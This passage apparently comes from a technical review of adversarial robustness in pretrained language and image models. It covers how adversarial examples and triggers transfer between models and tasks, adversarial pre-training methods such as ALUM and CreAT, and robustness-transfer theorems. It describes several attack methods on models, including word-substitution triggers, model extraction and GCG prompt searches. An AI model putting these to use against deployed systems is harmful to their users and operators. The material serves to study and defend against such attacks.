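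Many of the shared weaknesses may come from the task's training data. Yuan and colleagues worked out word-replacement rules that fool many models at once. In one news story, the rules changed "keep" to "preserve" and "President" to "Chairman", and all 63 classifiers got the topic wrong. Their explanation is that such examples exploit biases in the training set and defects in how models learn from it. All 63 classifiers learned from the same labelled news stories, so they could all have picked up the same bias even if no base model had it. Transfer between models fine-tuned for the same task is therefore poor evidence that the weakness comes from the base model.

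Some weaknesses extend beyond a single dataset. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers that read more like English than those of Wallace and colleagues. Putting "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" in front of negative film reviews reduced an LSTM's accuracy on them from 82.57% to 8.55%. When triggers were transferred between LSTMs trained on different collections of reviews, accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points, depending on the direction of transfer and whether the reviews were positive or negative. Between an LSTM and a BERT classifier trained on the same reviews, it fell by 14 to 51 points. Both collections are used to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, so these results show transfer only within one task.

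Transfer seems easier if two classifiers also come from the same base model. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) imagined a company that sells access to a fine-tuned BERT classifier. The attacker sends it texts, fine-tunes a public copy of BERT on its answers, and then looks for typing errors that fool the copy. On AG News, 47.5% to 59.3% of these altered texts also fooled the company's model when the two models were the same size, and 37.2% to 42.7% did when the sizes differed. The company's model misclassified only 5.5% of unaltered texts.

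The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared pre-training, because the copy was trained on the victim model's outputs for the same task. Testing the same typing errors on a BERT model fine-tuned for a different task would have been useful.

### Attacks that reach other tasks

Most comparisons of attacks across several tasks on one encoder have used images. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) looked for a single faint pattern that causes errors when added to any image. Their main encoders had learned from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without its labels. Ban and Dong made some patterns by attacking a classification head for ImageNet's categories, and others by increasing the activity in the encoder's first layer, which required no labels. They chose this layer because fine-tuning changes the early layers least.

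They then added each pattern to the inputs of ten models, fine-tuned from the same encoder for tasks such as recognising cars, pets or food. These are the error rates for one encoder, ResNet101, including errors that the models would have made without an attack:

| Target of the attack | Errors on ImageNet | Average errors on the ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet head | 88.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet head, with an improved search | 94.6% | 59.4% |
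| First layer of the encoder | 37.4% | 67.0% |

The attacks through the head worked best on the task the head was for, and the attack on the encoder worked best on tasks the attacker had never seen. This resembles the example with two tasks.

The gap between the two attacks was smaller on ResNet50, a smaller encoder, where the improved attack through the head caused 69.3% errors on the ten tasks and the simple attack on the first layer caused 71.2%. Attacks on the encoder's internal features do not always do better than attacks through the head. Ban and Dong tried six others on ResNet101, and their average error rates were between 40% and 49%, about the same as for the simpler attack through the head. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Patterns aimed at the middle layers did more damage on ImageNet, but those aimed at the lowest layers transferred best to the fine-tuned models.

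In one of Ban and Dong's tests, the weakness a classifier inherited from its base model got worse as fine-tuning went on, even though the classifier was moving further from that base. It got 55.02% of the attacked images right after five passes through the fine-tuning data, but only 28.96% by the nineteenth. Its accuracy on clean images rose by 1.63 points between those passes.

Zhou and colleagues tested Ban and Dong's first-layer attack with patterns made from a different, smaller image collection, CIFAR10. On all six encoders, it did worse than the simpler attack through an ImageNet head, with success rates of 25% to 47% against 42% to 49%. They say this is because Ban and Dong's method relies heavily on having the pre-training images. Their own attack, which succeeded 53% to 62% of the time, trains a small network to produce a pattern that pushes the encoder's vectors away from their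 original positions and alters the fine texture of the image. Each team found that its own attack was the best, which is a reason for some caution about the exact margins, but both also found that attacks made without a task can match or beat attacks through a head on unseen tasks.

### From one classifier to very different systems

The tasks in those experiments were similar, since they were mostly image classification. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They attacked CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, which many developers use as a component of larger systems. CLIP represents each small patch of an image by a vector. The attack changes the image slightly so that, in every layer, each patch's vector points as far as possible away from its original direction.

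Hu and colleagues tested the altered images on more than 20 systems for four kinds of task. For comparison, they also made images by attacking SAN, a system that divides a picture into labelled regions, through its own training loss. Each row of the table uses that task's usual score, and higher is better.

| System and task | No attack | Attack on SAN | Attack on CLIP's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
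| SAN, labelling regions | 54.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| DeOP, labelling regions | 48.7 | 37.2 | 5.7 |
| Detic, finding objects | 51.1 | 39.4 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA, answering questions about images | 54.1 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

The attack on CLIP's encoder harmed SAN slightly more than the attack on SAN itself did, although it used neither SAN's head nor any labels. It harmed the other systems far more than the attack on SAN did. The attack on SAN transferred to object detection to some extent but hardly affected LLaVA. Attacks can therefore transfer between tasks, at least when both tasks depend on what is in a picture and where it is.

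LLaVA also held up better than the other systems against the attack on the encoder. One reason may be that it uses a larger version of CLIP's encoder than the one Hu and colleagues attacked, so the attack had to transfer to a different encoder as well as a new task. Hu and colleagues suggest another reason, that such systems can often guess an answer from the question's wording without relying much on the image.

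### Inheritance in language models

These results may not carry over to text. The early layers of an image encoder detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture. An attacker can also add the same faint pattern to every image, but someone who can only type words has no equally faint pattern to add to every sentence.

Text models can nevertheless inherit weaknesses, depending on how developers adapt them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched for triggers on pre-trained language models using only plain text. They then tested the triggers on models fine-tuned with prompts, a method that turns the task into a gap to fill, such as "It was ___" after a review, which the model fills with a word like "great" or "terrible". The triggers severely reduced performance on a range of tasks, although the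 search had used none of those tasks, and they transferred well between language models.

Conventionally fine-tuned models, which replace the word-prediction head with a new one as the review classifier does, were not vulnerable to the same triggers. A plausible explanation is that the triggers disrupted word prediction, which prompt-based models still use to give their answers. If so, whether a fine-tuned model inherits a weakness depends on which parts of the base model it keeps.

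Researchers reported in December 2025 that fine-tuned language models inherit weaknesses of the released base model from which they come.

### From a task back to the base model

A fine-tuned model can inherit the base model's weaknesses because it starts as a copy of that model. There is no equally direct reason for the base model to share a fine-tuned model's weaknesses. A sentiment classifier may fail because of its head, biases in its labelled reviews, or changes fine-tuning made to the encoder, none of which are present in the base model. It may also fail because of a weakness the encoder had before fine-tuning. A successful attack on the classifier doesn't show which of these caused the failure.

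None of these studies directly measures transfer from a fine-tuned model back to its base model. The closest evidence is a plot by Zhou and colleagues of where images attacked through a classification head fall among the pre-trained encoder's features. Many of the images appear to have moved only within their own class. But that head was for classifying the pre-training images and was added to the encoder for the attack, and the plot does not give a rate of transfer.

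A direct test on text would not be difficult. Researchers could take reviews that fool a fine-tuned BERT, run the original and altered versions through the base model, and measure how far each vector moves. Because any change of wording moves the vector somewhat, they could use Jin and colleagues' random synonym swaps as a control, with the same number of words changed in each review. They could then keep the base encoder fixed, fit heads for unrelated tasks, and compare how often the two kinds of change cause errors. If the adversarial reviews caused no more errors than the random swaps, they would mostly reflect a problem with the sentiment classifier, and there would be little reason to expect them to help repair the base model.

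## Adversarial training during pre-training

Developers can make pre-training adversarial by attacking the embeddings of the pre-training text, which requires no task examples. Liu and colleagues did this in 2020 with ALUM, and the main follow-up, CreAT, came out in 2023. Both methods improved BERT-type models on a range of downstream tasks, including some tests designed to be hard for language models. It is much less clear whether they made the models harder to attack.

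### One gradient step per batch

For ALUM, Liu and colleagues trained a model the size of the smaller BERT on 13 gigabytes of English Wikipedia, using ordinary pre-training without attacks for the first 500,000 steps. Starting the attacks late saves computation, and they found that it also let them leave out a compute-heavy stabilising term used in SMART, an earlier fine-tuning method with a similar smoothness penalty.

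For the next 500,000 steps, each batch of 256 passages goes through the model three times. The model first predicts the hidden words from the unaltered embeddings $x$. The training program then adds a tiny random vector $\delta$ to the embeddings, and the model predicts again. The gradient of the difference between these two predictions gives the direction in which $\delta$ should move to make the difference larger, and the program takes a single step that way:

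$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\, l(f(x),\,f(x+\delta))\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the model's predictions, $l$ is the loss that compares them, and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ limits every component of $\delta$ to at most $\epsilon = 0.00001$ in either direction. The model then predicts a third time, using the new $\delta$, and the program updates the parameters to reduce

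$$l(f(x),\,y)+\alpha\, l(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the hidden words $y$, and the second is the virtual adversarial term, which penalises changes in the model's own prediction. Liu and colleagues set the second term's weight $\alpha$ to 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. They found that a larger weight helped pre-training, which they attributed to the unreliable labels used there.

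Even with a weight of 10, the penalty can be small next to the ordinary loss. In the earlier example with three fitting words, the perturbation shifted the prediction by 0.007. Multiplied by 10, this would add 0.07 to an ordinary loss of 1.20.

A single gradient step only roughly approximates the worst perturbation. Liu and colleagues note that more steps would come closer but require more computation.

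### The price of a step

By Liu and colleagues' count, the attack adds two forward passes and one backward pass to the usual one of each. They write that an adversarial step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary one. If this meant 1.5 times as long, the whole run would have taken as much time as 1.25 million ordinary steps. But they also trained an ordinary BERT for what they call roughly the same time, and that model got 1.6 million steps. This implies that an adversarial step took about 2.2 times as long:

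$$\frac{1.6-0.5}{0.5}=2.2$$

The higher figure is more plausible. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so three forward and two backward passes should take about 2.3 times as long as one of each.

The full run took 10 days on a machine with 16 V100 GPUs. Each adversarial step took 2.2 times as much compute as a normal step, and the attack accounted for nearly four of the 10 days.

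### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

The ordinary BERT with 1.6 million steps is a control, because extra training alone improves a model. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models without adversarial training. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, same time as ALUM | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
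| ANLI development set, accuracy | 48.2 | 48.9 | 52.6 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (AddSent), F1 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

MNLI and SQuAD are standard tests. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage, and F1 measures how much its answer overlaps with the correct one. The other three tests are designed to be harder. ANLI uses sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model, and Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the right ending to a description of an everyday situation, and the wrong endings are selected to mislead models.

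ALUM beat the BERT model trained for the same amount of time on all five evaluations, with larger gains on the three hard sets than on MNLI. On ANLI, the gain was smaller on the test set (from 47.8% to 50.1%) than on the development set.

ALUM also helped on text unlike the Wikipedia articles used in pre-training. F1 rose from 84.6 to 86.9 on a biomedical task that involves finding disease names. Liu and colleagues compared ALUM only with the shorter BERT run on this task, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing time.

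They also took RoBERTa, which already had ordinary pre-training on 160 gigabytes of text, and continued its pre-training for 100,000 steps. Without an attack, the extra steps barely changed accuracy. MNLI accuracy in the larger model went from 90.2% to 90.3%, and accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, fell from 96.4% to 96.3%. With ALUM, the scores rose to 90.9% and 96.6%. These gains are small, but they are harder to attribute to longer training, since ordinary steps on the same text had stopped helping.

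With ALUM, RoBERTa's accuracy on the ANLI test set rose from 49.7% to 57.0%, the largest gain on any of the hard sets. The evidence for this gain is weaker because Liu and colleagues took the lower figure from another team's paper and did not report RoBERTa's accuracy after the same number of ordinary training steps. On the development set, accuracy fell slightly in the first of ANLI's three increasingly difficult rounds, from 73.8% to 73.3%, and rose by about 4 points in each of the other two.

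Adversarial training often makes image classifiers worse on clean images, so it is surprising that ALUM improved ordinary scores. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The conflict between robustness and clean accuracy may be specific to supervised learning, and training on unlabelled text may avoid it. Small changes to embeddings may also stay closer to realistic inputs than small changes to pixels do.

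### Fixed hard examples and adaptive attacks

ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag are fixed sets of hard examples. Their makers wrote or selected the examples before ALUM existed, and every new model gets the same ones. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed against the very model and defence under test. For $n$ test inputs with correct answers $y_i$, the two kinds of accuracy are:

$$A_{\text{fixed}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(z_i)=y_i\big],\qquad A_{\text{adaptive}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{z\in\mathcal S(x_i)}\mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(z)=y_i\big]$$

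The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. In the fixed test, $z_i$ is a hard example that stays the same for every model. In the adaptive test, the attacker searches all allowed versions of the input $x_i$, and the model fails if any of them fools it. If the fixed examples are among the allowed versions, adaptive accuracy can never be higher than fixed accuracy, and it may be far lower. Real attackers can search only some of the versions, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

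In Jin and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy barely fell on reviews altered to fool a convolutional network, but it misclassified most of another set of film reviews when TextFooler attacked it directly. Testing BERT only on the reviews altered to fool the convolutional network would have made it seem very robust.

Liu and colleagues cite TextFooler's attack on the Yelp classifier as a reason to want adversarial pre-training, but they did not run TextFooler or any other adaptive attack on the models they trained. There is reason to doubt that ALUM would help much against TextFooler. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that adversarial training mainly strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training. The perturbations used in ALUM's training are almost certainly far too small to turn one word into another, as TextFooler does.

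Higher scores on hard examples may instead reflect better general language skills. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CreAT, reports that DeBERTa, a newer BERT-type model, averaged 68.1% on the ANLI test set without adversarial pre-training. RoBERTa with ALUM had reached 57.0%. The models and fine-tuning data differ, so this comparison does not measure ALUM's effect, but it shows that ordinary improvements in pre-training can raise such scores a great deal.

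Fixed test sets are still useful because they take little effort to run, they make models easy to compare, and a model that fails them is clearly not robust. The table for BERT is good evidence that ALUM helps with the kinds of difficult inputs that people had already collected, but weak evidence about what would happen if someone attacked the ALUM model itself.

### Fooling the head without moving the encoder

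Developers keep only BERT's encoder for fine-tuning, so an attack used in pre-training should find weaknesses in the encoder. Wu and colleagues argue that the usual attack often fails to do this because a perturbation can change the model's final prediction while barely changing the encoder's representation.

Suppose that an encoder represents a text as (0.1, 0.99), and the head answers yes if the first number is positive. An attack that moves the representation to (−0.1, 0.99) flips the answer but hardly changes the representation. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Another perturbation might move the original vector to (0.6, 0.8), a much larger change with a similarity of 0.86, but the answer is still yes, with a wider margin. An attacker who looks only at the head's answer would choose the first perturbation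 and never find the second.

Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern while fine-tuning BERT on four tasks. During the first fifth of training, they recorded how much each attack raised the loss and lowered the cosine similarity of the encoder's output vectors. Plain adversarial training, which attacks only the loss, always raised the loss more than random noise did. On sentiment classification and MNLI, it also moved the representation a good deal, and accuracy improved by about one point. On HellaSwag, it moved the representation no more than random noise did, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The result on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, was similar but milder, with the attack moving the representation only slightly more than noise did.

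The pattern comes from only four tasks, and other differences between them could explain it. For example, HellaSwag and DREAM are much harder for BERT than the other two. Still, the pattern suggested a simple change to the attack.

CreAT gives the attacker a second aim, which is to move the representation:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\; D\big[q(y\mid x),\,p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\big]-\tau\,S\big[h(x,\theta),\,h(x+\delta,\theta)\big]$$

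The first term is the usual divergence between the correct answer $q$ and the model's prediction $p$ under perturbation. In the second, $h$ is the encoder's output and $S$ is cosine similarity. This term is subtracted, so the attacker gains by making the original and perturbed representations less similar, and $\tau$ sets the term's weight. With $\tau=0$, CreAT becomes plain adversarial training.

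CreAT uses the similarity term only in the attack, to find a perturbation $\delta^*$ that disturbs the encoder's representation. It then trains the model on the average of two ordinary losses, one for the clean input and one for the perturbed input, with the same correct answer for both. This trains the model to answer correctly despite the perturbation, but does not directly reward the encoder for keeping its representation unchanged.

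In pre-training, the "right answer" is the word in the corpus. ALUM avoids using that word as the target for perturbed text. The experiments do not show whether CreAT would have worked better with a virtual adversarial loss.

### CreAT in fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues first compared the methods in fine-tuning, using the original BERT and ordinary test questions. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to make more use of each gradient pass. RACE is a set of reading-comprehension questions.

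| Fine-tuning method | MNLI | DREAM | HellaSwag | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 65.3 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 62.8 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 64.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.2 | 63.8 | 36.0 | 63.0 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 68.0 |

All the adversarial methods helped about equally on MNLI, but on RACE all except CreAT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over five tasks, including three harder ones, CreAT gained 2.0 points, while plain adversarial training lost 0.8.

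Part of the drop on HellaSwag may come from a badly chosen step size. FreeLB scored 36.6 with an attack step size of 0.1 and 39.8 with 0.001. Plain adversarial training might also have done better with a weaker attack. Wu and colleagues fairly count CreAT's lower sensitivity to this setting as an advantage, but this sensitivity gap makes it harder to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from targeting the encoder.

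An attack on the encoder alone is not enough either. When Wu and colleagues removed the first term of the formula, so that the attack was optimized only to move the representation, MNLI accuracy fell to 83.5%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. They left explaining this to future work. Perhaps some large movements of the representation don't help the classifier learn the boundary it needs.

### CreAT in pre-training

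The argument about heads and encoders should matter most in pre-training, since the head is discarded afterwards. Wu and colleagues continued BERT's pre-training for 100,000 steps with each method, then fine-tuned the resulting models in the ordinary way. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases when they share most of their words but may differ in meaning because of word order.

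| Continued pre-training | HellaSwag | PAWS, Quora questions | PAWS, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.6 | 88.5 | 92.0 |
| FreeLB | 42.7 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 43.1 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| CreAT | 43.8 | 90.2 | 93.1 |

The ranking of the methods fits the argument, but the differences are small. Plain adversarial training achieved between two-fifths and three-quarters of CreAT's gain over ordinary pre-training. It hurt performance on HellaSwag when used in fine-tuning, but not when used in pre-training.

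The gains were larger on AdvGLUE, a collection of attacked examples from several GLUE tasks. It includes changes to individual words, changes to whole sentences and examples written by people. On the development set, the original BERT averaged 35.4%. Ordinary continued pre-training raised this to 36.4% and CreAT to 39.1%. CreAT also did better than the original BERT fine-tuned with FreeLB, which scored 37.6%.

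About half of CreAT's advantage over ordinary continued pre-training comes from one of AdvGLUE's six parts, a set of MNLI sentence pairs. Ordinary continued pre-training lowered the score there from 32.6% to 27.6%, while CreAT raised it to 36.0%. CreAT's absolute scores are also low. The sentiment part has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%, but the CreAT model got only 35.3% right. Scores can fall below chance because AdvGLUE consists of examples that had already fooled models.

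CreAT raised DeBERTa's average score on the AdvGLUE test set from 59.1% to 61.1%. Scores rose for sentiment, duplicate questions and question answering, but fell on all three parts that test whether one sentence follows from another, in one case from 78.9% to 72.0%. We would expect more even gains if adversarial pre-training had made the encoder generally robust.

Another problem is that Wu and colleagues matched the BERT runs by steps instead of time. A CreAT step needs at least twice the computation of an ordinary one, so the control received at most half as much computation. ALUM's comparison is fairer in this respect. More computation might not have helped the control much, since 100,000 ordinary steps had raised its AdvGLUE average by only one point, but nobody ran a longer control.

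No experiment directly compares CreAT and ALUM in pre-training with the same model and data. The closest comparison is on the ANLI test set, where Wu and colleagues' CreAT version of BERT averaged 49.7% and the ALUM version 50.1%. ALUM trained from scratch, while CreAT continued from a pre-trained model, and the fine-tuning data also differed, so these results don't show which attack is better. They do give some reason to doubt that an attack without the similarity term is useless for the encoder.

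CreAT also allows larger perturbations than ALUM. It limits the combined length of all the changes to a passage to 0.1. ALUM limits the change to each number in the embeddings, which for a passage of 256 tokens allows a combined length of at most 0.0044, about 23 times smaller. Both methods still search only near the original embeddings, and Wu and colleagues, too, measured robustness on fixed sets.

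### Would random noise do as well?

If adversarial training helps by making the model smoother, the perturbations may not need to be adversarial. Adding random noise to the embeddings also smooths predictions, without the extra passes needed to find an adversarial direction. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random perturbations gave gains similar to adversarial ones, and they tested in fine-tuning whether random noise is enough. In AlphaNLI, a model chooses which of two explanations best fits a short story.

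| Fine-tuning method | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random noise | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

The paper claims that plain adversarial training beat noise on all three tasks, but on AlphaNLI the two methods score the same, and both score below ordinary fine-tuning. On DREAM the difference is 0.4 points, smaller than the usual variation between runs on that task. MNLI is the only task with a clear benefit from searching for the worst direction. The objection is therefore a serious one for the plain method.

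It applies much less to CreAT, which beat noise by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Random noise is unlikely to fall along the few directions that disturb the encoder most, and an attack aimed only at the head may not search for them.

Neither team tried random noise in pre-training, where it would be an especially useful control. ALUM already begins each attack with a random perturbation, so the experiment would only need to drop the gradient step and keep the smoothness penalty. The time saved could go into more training steps. If that model matched ALUM's 52.6% on ANLI, the benefit would come from smoothness in general and would be little evidence of resistance to an attacker.

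### Decoder models in 2025 and 2026

ALUM and CreAT used encoders that fill in hidden words, while most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pre-trained a decoder at scale against worst-case changes to its input, though several studies come close in some respects.

The min-max objective itself has reached decoder pre-training, but with the attack on the model's weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used

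$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L_{\text{PT}}(\theta+\epsilon),$$

where $L_{\text{PT}}$ is the pre-training loss and $\epsilon$ is now a small change to the parameters $\theta$. The aim is a model that loses less of what it has learned when later training changes its weights. This says nothing directly about altered prompts, and Watts and colleagues were not trying to defend against them.

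Because the method roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, they also tried using it only near the end of training. They took a model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the method to train it on another 50 billion. After further training on mathematics, it still forgot 31% less than a normally trained model.

An attack on the input could follow the same schedule. If each step took 2.2 times the usual compute, as in ALUM, an attack during an extra 50 billion tokens after the first 4 trillion would add about 1.5% to the total compute. ALUM ran its attack for half of pre-training, and nobody knows whether such a short phase would be enough. But the estimate suggests that the extra compute per step does not by itself rule out adversarial pre-training for developers who can already afford pre-training.

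For everyone else, even ordinary pre-training is a serious obstacle to research. Steger and colleagues say they tried random token splits in pre-training only on a very small model because pre-training takes so much compute.

*Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a decoder's embeddings and describes the work as a contribution to pre-training. However, a small network learns the perturbations together with the language model, and both are trained to fit the text better; neither is trained to raise the loss, as an adversary would be. The text experiments also use WikiText-2, a small corpus, and measure how well the model predicts unfamiliar kinds of text.

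Embedding attacks on decoders are now common after pre-training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on several methods that use them to make models resist harmful prompts. At that stage developers have a behaviour they want to prevent, which gives the attacker a clear target.

The closest attempt in pre-training is probably Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*. They trained a three-layer decoder from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens. They changed the model's gradients instead of attacking its inputs. After the model predicts the next tokens, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input embedding. A second loss, with a weight of 2, trains the model so that the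 original input token can be recovered from that gradient. The idea comes from image classifiers, where robust models tend to have gradients that people can interpret.

Gabrielli and colleagues ran a new attack on each finished model, which ALUM and CreAT did not do. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for a nonsensical opening that leads the model to the same continuation as the real opening. It succeeded 95.9% of the time against the ordinary model and 82.8% against the variant that was best at recovering its input. Ordinary prediction became slightly worse, with perplexity rising from 4.83 to 5.08.

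For another variant, the attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the training and got the same result, but they say it needs deeper investigation. GCG chooses its tokens by following gradients, which this training deliberately reshapes, so one possible explanation is that harmful openings still exist but GCG can no longer find them. This has happened with defences for image classifiers. An adaptive attack would take the defence into account, for example by searching with the model's output probabilities alone. Until someone tries such an attack on a much larger model, the 82.8% is the more believable figure.

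## Whether robustness from pre-training reaches the downstream task

Developers who build classifiers from an adversarially pre-trained encoder will want to know whether any robustness gained in pre-training is still present after adaptation to the downstream task. This is called robustness transfer, and it differs from the transfer of adversarial examples between models. The tests of ALUM and CreAT used fixed sets of hard examples, so they did not measure robustness transfer under a fresh attack. More exact results exist for image classifiers and for simplified transformers.

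Whether robustness from pre-training reaches the downstream task depends largely on how developers adapt the model. The easiest case to analyse is linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained encoder and trains only a new linear head.

### How far an attack can move the representation

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about linear probing. In linear probing, the head scores each possible answer by multiplying the encoder's vector $g(x)$ by a table of weights $W$, which has one row per answer. An attack on the input can change the scores only by moving the vector, so an attack that moves it only slightly can't change the scores much.

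Nern and colleagues measure this movement with the adversarial sensitivity score:

$$\mathrm{AS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

For each of $n$ inputs, an attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that moves the vector farthest, and the score is the average of these distances. The score doesn't use labels, so a developer can compute it on inputs from a new task before training a head.

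The first theorem limits the loss that an attack can add. With the usual classification loss, it gives, for any set of inputs and any labels,

$$\text{average loss under attack}-\text{average clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_j\|W_j\|_2\cdot\mathrm{AS}.$$

Multiplying a distance by the norm of the largest row of $W$ gives the largest possible change in a score. The factor of 2 is needed because an attack can lower the right answer's score while raising the others. To cover new inputs from the same source, the theorem adds a sampling-error term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

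The second theorem deals with a single prediction. If the model's answer is $y$, no allowed attack can change it as long as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;<\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2},$$

where $s_j$ is the score that the head gives answer $j$ on the clean input. The right-hand side is the normalised margin, which is the distance from the vector to the nearest boundary between two answers.

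Suppose the head scores "positive" 1.2 higher than "negative" for some review, and the difference between the two rows of weights has a norm of 3. The margin is then 1.2/3 = 0.4. If no attack can move the vector by more than 0.3, the gap in scores can shrink by at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the answer is safe. If an attack can move the vector by 0.5, the gap can shrink by up to 1.5, but the answer flips only if a movement of that size is within about 37° of the most harmful direction, so the theorem leaves this case undecided.

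Nern and colleagues also recommend keeping the head's weights small, since the first bound grows with them. When they penalised large weights, the loss added by an attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46 on one task. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because halving every weight would reduce the added loss without changing any answers or the margin in the second theorem.

The proofs use only the distance between two vectors, so the allowed changes could be word substitutions instead of changes to an image. A developer could search, much as TextFooler does, for the rewording that moves BERT's vector farthest. But the search may miss the worst rewording and underestimate how far the vector can move, so a "safe" answer might not be safe. The image experiments have the same weakness because they measure the movement with gradient steps.

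The second theorem would also help little in predicting the next word. The margin depends on the closest competing word, so it is close to zero when "film" and "movie" fit almost equally well. An attack that swapped one for the other would break the guarantee without doing any harm.

### Robust encoders on unfamiliar images

For their main experiments, Nern and colleagues used two encoders that had been adversarially trained with labels, one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. They kept each encoder fixed and trained heads for three tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (landscapes and buildings). The last column gives the share of images for which the second theorem's condition held.

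| Encoder | Downstream task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
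| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The attacker could change each pixel by 8/255 of the brightness range for the CIFAR-100 encoder but only 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

Both theorems held in every case, but the bounds were loose. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the first theorem bounded the loss an attack could add at 8.6, and the actual attack added 0.74. Over the six cases, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured value, partly because it assumes that every movement goes in the worst direction for the head. The second theorem also missed most of the actual robustness. On CIFAR-10, its condition held for 13.4% of images, while 42.2% were still classified correctly under attack.

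Under attack, the ImageNet encoder kept nearly all its accuracy on the Intel photographs but lost most or all of it on the two sets of small images. Its sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10, so a developer with some unlabelled CIFAR-10 images could have seen the problem before training a head.

The collapse is partly due to how Nern and colleagues resized the images. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 256 pixels across to match ImageNet. Enlarging them only to 128 pixels raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. The sensitivity score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. The score is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not predict how much robust accuracy will remain.

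The main experiments don't include an ordinarily trained encoder for comparison, but a smaller experiment does. Nern and colleagues trained a network to predict the orientation of simple drawn shapes, then fitted heads to predict the shapes' size and position. The sensitivity score was 2.29 after adversarial training and 23.8 after ordinary training. A network with random weights scored 29.25, so ordinary training helped only a little under this attack.

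The encoders in all of these experiments learned from labelled data. The experiments therefore support the idea that a robust encoder can pass its robustness on to a downstream task, but not that attacks on unlabelled text produce a robust encoder.

### Fixed encoders and full fine-tuning

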